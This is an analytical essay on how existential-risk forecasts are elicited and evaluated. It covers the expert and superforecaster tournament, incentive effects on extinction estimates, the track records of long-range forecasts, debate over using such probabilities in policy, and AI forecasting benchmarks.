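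A commenter on Astral Codex Ten directed the charge at the experts instead, citing selection into the field and the need to earn a living, but admitted to not being quite that cynical. The unpaid estimates of the experts and the superforecasters can't settle the matter.

### What participants remember

Several participants have described the tournament publicly. Their complaints are mostly about effort and expertise.

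Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

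One participant, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, said they didn't deserve the label and that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. One of their teammates maintained that humanity can't go extinct unless God decides to end the world. Another participant, who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster, found it tedious to keep rewording the same general scepticism for slightly different questions. This person felt that asking about so many routes to extinction pushed people to take the risk seriously, as a loaded opinion poll might, and soon dropped out.

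A biology expert gave higher estimates of biological risk than the superforecasters did but couldn't persuade them, partly because the tournament restricted the sharing of dangerous information. On AI, the expert had little to contribute and "just went with what everyone else was predicting", which forecasters can do without a financial motive.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement describe the work as slow. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another kept going partly for the money and partly out of a sense of commitment. None describes lowering a forecast because nobody would be alive to reward a higher one. But only a handful of participants chose to comment, and people don't always notice or admit such motives.

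The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, released two reviews of the tournament's original report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the report with the journal article. Claude judged that some of the changes may have reflected the reviewers' comments, but that the article didn't incorporate several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude might be mistaken. More statistics would help readers judge how much chance could have affected medians based on about 30 AI experts, but they wouldn't show whether those experts reported their real beliefs.

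### Comparing extinction with catastrophe

If the lack of any reward after extinction lowered the superforecasters' figures, extinction should make up an unusually small share of their catastrophe estimates. It makes up about 11% of their estimate (1 of 9 percentage points), compared with 30% of the experts' (6 of 20).

This comparison can't separate incentives from beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that a fraction s of catastrophes would end in extinction, and that incentives multiply the catastrophe estimate by a and the extinction estimate by b. The reported share is then

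(b/a) × s.

The superforecasters' 11% isn't enough to determine both s and b/a. Honest forecasters would produce this figure if they thought that 11% of catastrophes would end in extinction. Forecasters who agreed with the experts' 30% would also produce it if they shaded their extinction estimates down by a further factor of 2.7. In that case, the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate would imply an honest extinction estimate of about 2.7% instead of 1%.

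The superforecasters had good reasons to think that few catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. As Alexander notes, people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated groups. He suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because it could hunt down survivors. The superforecasters' estimates for different causes fit this reasoning.

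| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The organisers asked about the two kinds of pathogen in a separate survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. As with the Metaculus forecasts, incentives could have lowered all the extinction figures together, but they can't explain why extinction's share of catastrophe risk is about ten times as large for AI as for nuclear war.

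Incentives specific to extinction also don't explain most of the disagreement about AI. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction is 7.9 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for an AI catastrophe is 5.6 times as high. Only the remaining factor of 1.4 comes from disagreement about how many AI catastrophes would end in extinction. The groups also disagreed about milder disasters that nearly everyone would survive. Clancy reports that experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, while superforecasters put it at 4%.

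The agreement about asteroids and other non-human causes is a further reason for doubt. If superforecasters had shaded their extinction forecasts and experts hadn't, the two groups would have matched at 0.004% only if the superforecasters privately thought the risk was higher than the experts did. But unlike the risk from AI, the frequency of asteroid impacts can be estimated from the geological record, so anyone who shaded that forecast would have had to depart from a number that others could look up.

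Karger's description leaves open whether the accuracy bonus for 2030 covers the question about extinction by 2030. If it does, participants had a small financial reason to understate that risk but not the risks by 2050 and 2100, so comparing forecasts across the three deadlines offers another rough check on the effect of incentives.

| Deadline | Extinction as a share of AI catastrophe, experts | The same share, superforecasters | Experts' share divided by superforecasters' |
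|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.7 |
| 2050 | 22% | 4.1% | 5.4 |
| 2100 | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |

If the bonus had affected superforecasters much more than experts, the last column should drop sharply between 2030 and 2050, but it hardly changes. The large drop comes between 2050 and 2100, when the payment scheme stays the same. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of the bonus, because the bonus may have lowered both groups' figures equally, and beliefs about AI also change with the deadline.

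Questions about spending can show participants' priorities without asking them to state a tiny probability. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. The superforecasters also rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction and may have thought that work on AI risk received too little money, so their choice doesn't necessarily mean that they were more worried than they admitted. When asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet, they put nuclear war first, which matches their higher estimate of nuclear catastrophe.

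The superforecasters' answers also changed with the assumptions in the question. Among those who completed the survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. This rise is evidence against the idea that they always entered the lowest possible number for strategic reasons, because a reward would be just as useless after extinction under that assumption. It isn't evidence against a consistent understatement, because dividing every small probability by the same factor would have produced the same roughly fourfold rise.

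### Later groups of experts

The institute next ran a smaller project on AI alone, with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and the worried group's was 25%. Over about eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 30. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the two groups came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their minds.

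The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of outcomes that included extinction and the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics were willing to report a high risk from AI, which fits a sincere belief that the danger is further away. This is limited evidence of sincerity, because some of these outcomes leave survivors and nobody expects a forecasting reputation to last 1,000 years.

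Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures, but for different questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The question assumed that someone would develop AI able to outperform humans at every task, and it covered outcomes other than extinction. The most comparable XPT figure is the AI experts' 6% for extinction by 2100, given human-level AI by 2070. Karger says that earlier studies of existential risk generally just collected experts' opinions, without rewarding accuracy.

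The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to collect experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Questioning the same people repeatedly can show whether individuals change their minds, which is hard to tell from surveys of different people. Organisers can pay for accuracy on questions about the next few years of AI progress, but for extinction they still have to choose between collecting unpaid opinions and rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

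## Whether short-term accuracy vouches for long-range forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result, but a forecaster's record on other questions might show how much to trust the forecast. The record is useful for this only if skill at predicting ordinary events over the next year or two carries over to predicting unprecedented events in the distant future.

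### The XPT's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions on AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

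Individual participants did worse than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the eventual outcomes of four questions. Three were about scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

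| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much these results favour the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they all reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the averages suggest that an observer should multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5. If the four were independent, the multiplier would be the product of the four ratios, about 65. The true figure is probably much nearer to 2.5, because the same advances raised all the scores.

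The experts' advantage on these questions concerns the speed of AI progress, so it only partly supports their forecasts of extinction. Even assuming human-level AI by 2070, superforecasters put the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 1%, while AI experts put it at 6%, so superforecasters who fully accepted the experts' timetable would still disagree with them about the danger.

On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI, but there it made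 their forecasts more accurate.

### A correlation near zero

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters have a better record, but these results give no reason to prefer their 1% estimate for extinction to the experts' 6%, or the reverse.

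It would be a mistake to conclude that skill has nothing to do with beliefs about extinction. A few dozen questions measure skill poorly, and random error in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. Suppose that the reliability is 25% and that the true correlation between skill and low estimates of extinction is 0.3. The expected correlation in the data is then only 0.15. With 120 participants, the margin of error would be about 0.18 either way, so a study of that size would often miss the relationship.

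The choice of questions also makes it harder to judge long-range forecasts by short-term scores. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future, so they would get similar scores on those questions whichever group was right about 2100. Where they disagreed, the errors could cancel out. A participant who expected all technology to advance quickly would have gained on the AI questions and lost on the climate ones, ending up with an average score. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more closely related to beliefs about AI risk, but four linked outcomes are too few to show it.

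More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. Even then, the main questions will be 70 years from resolving.

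### Forecasts that came due after decades

Older long-range forecasts provide little useful evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Muehlhauser's researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially.

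Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody could tell whether a wrong prediction had been a confident one. Studies rarely compared forecasts with a simple method, such as extending a trend, which would have shown how hard the questions were. Incentives were also weak. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises ever checked the forecasts, and some studies that did plan to check them used improper scoring rules.

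Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. But most questions in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, had horizons of one to six months. An earlier Tetlock project included some questions with 25-year horizons, but these hadn't yet resolved.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give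 long-range forecasting a fair chance.

Participants counted as experts on a subject if they had worked or published on it. The table compares their average Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple methods. One assigns every event a probability of 0%, and the other assigns every event the rate at which events in that subject happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

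| Subject and horizon | Always 0% | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

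Nuclear experts still forecast better than non-experts at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Experts on borders had no advantage at any horizon, and errors on that subject grew about two and a half times as fast with time. In these two subjects, experts who were better over five years stayed better over 25, but two subjects are very few to support a general rule.

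The study also tested Tetlock and colleagues' expectation that experts would exaggerate dangers that make their own field look important. Nuclear experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by an average of 4 percentage points, but non-experts overestimated it by 6. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. However, the researchers had promised anonymity, which removes much of the reward for sounding alarmed, so the results don't show how the same experts would have answered in public.

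The nuclear results depend on three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006, and no other country on the list became a declared nuclear power. Tetlock and his colleagues admit to posing easy questions in a calm period of history. They also gave forecasters only 11 answers to choose from (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and told them to round anything below 5% down to 0%. As a result, 65% of the answers were 0%, and the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

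It does reveal a common error in extending a risk over time. A constant 10% risk in every five-year period adds up to

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula requires. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, so some of them may have expected it to fall. But if participants in the XPT made the same error, their estimates for 2100 would be too low compared with their estimates for 2030, and incentives would have nothing to do with it.

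### One nuclear war would reverse the ranking

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the experts have the better record, with an average Brier score of about 0.01 against 0.06 for the other forecasters (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse record, 0.85 against 0.73. The ranking depends entirely on a single outcome, and that outcome is weak evidence about the risk. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one.

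The two groups gave nearly the same forecasts of nuclear war for 2047 and 2097, so knowing which group is more skilled doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The experts' record on nuclear weapons might still be a reason to prefer their forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of cataclysms because it penalizes forecasters who dismiss a cataclysm that then occurs. That penalty can be applied only if someone survives to score the forecasts.

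### Full accuracy scoring

Waiting 25 years to find out who forecasts well is impractical, and even the usual way of identifying good forecasters requires about 100 questions that resolve within months. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out that some tournaments can't supply them, because their questions take years to resolve or the organisers can't wait.

Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, propose using the unresolved questions as well. Full accuracy scoring combines a forecaster's accuracy on resolved questions with a comparison to other forecasters on the rest. In a simple version, a forecaster who reports r would receive these penalties:

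(r − outcome)² if the question has resolved, (r − m)² if it is still open,

where m is the crowd's combined forecast, as in proxy scoring. The organiser averages the penalties over all the questions and replaces m with the outcome whenever a question resolves.

Atanasov and colleagues conclude that the method finds skilled forecasters sooner. One reason is that a crowd's forecast is much less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose each event in a long series has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 50%. Scored against outcomes, the better forecaster has an expected advantage of 0.04 per question, but luck moves the difference by about 0.18 either way. An organiser would need about 60 questions to be roughly 95% sure of ranking the two correctly. If the forecasts are instead scored against a crowd that says 32% every time, the better forecaster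 is ahead from the first question.

The method depends on the crowd being nearly right. If the crowd said 45%, the forecaster who said 50% would always score better, and more open questions would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong forecaster.

For a question such as extinction by 2100, scorers would use the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome throughout the careers of everyone involved. Someone who says 3% when the crowd says 0.38% would lose only about 0.0007 on that question. Because the penalty is so small, full accuracy scoring would do little harm to a well-informed pessimist with a good record elsewhere, but it would also hardly help to identify one.

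### Whether extinction probabilities should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no track record can make estimates of extinction from AI usable in government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic:

- Induction uses the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Analogies with the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution tell us nothing, in their view, about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
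- Deduction uses a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technology and politics.
- Subjective judgment asks others to trust the forecaster's number without a full explanation. A good record can earn this trust on geopolitical questions, but an excellent forecaster of elections who announced that aliens would land within a year wouldn't persuade anybody.

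The spread of answers in the XPT supports their description. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and a quarter put it too close to zero to see on a graph. But the two groups' medians agreed on the risk from asteroids and other non-human causes, for which data and theory are available.

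Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a number its own author can't explain doesn't provide one. They have in mind proposals to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, which would burden many people to guard against a speculative danger. They don't object to forecasting the risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts in their own decisions.

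A published reply defends the use of such numbers. It points out that critics also make claims about the future when they call a risk "negligible", and that readers interpret such words very differently. A number at least makes the disagreement visible. The reply also treats changes in a forecast as more valuable than its level. Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in December 2021, a few days after the question opened. It was 45% in late January and reached 70% on February 11, when some news organisations were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24.

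That example shows that probabilities can be useful for an event with few close precedents. But the question resolved in less than three months, and forecasters got new evidence from troop movements throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that, with AI, forecasters get little evidence that could raise or lower their estimates.

Stating probabilities also lets people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In the reply's example, a person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's total. Anyone can find this mistake when the estimates are numbers, but the phrase "very unlikely" would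 have hidden it. Still, it is easy to make such a mistake even when arguing for the value of precise probabilities.

The reply also suggests paying less attention to people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. The XPT's results give this some support for forecasts of the speed of progress, where superforecasters were surprised more than experts, but they don't yet support extending it to forecasts of extinction. Even if they did, the political argument would still hold, because a government could believe that a group of forecasters was reliable and still be unable to give citizens a reason they could examine. Policymakers who rely on these estimates can better justify their decisions when they use the arguments behind the estimates, or choose measures that make sense across the whole range from 0.38% to 3% and beyond.

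### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so an evaluator can measure their skill much more precisely than a person's. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and include one-off political events.

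In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system of that name was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Early in 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still ranked superforecasters first, ahead by 0.017 Brier points, and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. In July, sooner than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably drawn level. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

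In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. It objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. It also questioned whether the AI systems were really forecasting, since participants could see a recent market price for each market question and one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison relied on an extrapolation from 2024, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

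Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's data to test which entries improved on the market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than someone who copied the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but the median rests on only 57 resolved market questions. The evidence is therefore consistent with parity between the best humans and the best systems, but it can't show which of them adds more to the information in market prices.

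Researchers could try to save time by testing an AI system's forecasts on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into such tests, so the best method is to ask questions that are still unresolved and wait for the outcomes. For long-range forecasts, this brings back the delay that researchers were trying to avoid.

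Faster or more accurate forecasting does not solve the problem of predicting extinction either, because every resolved question about extinction has resolved "no". Developers who train a system on these questions will always reward the lowest forecast, however high the risk was.
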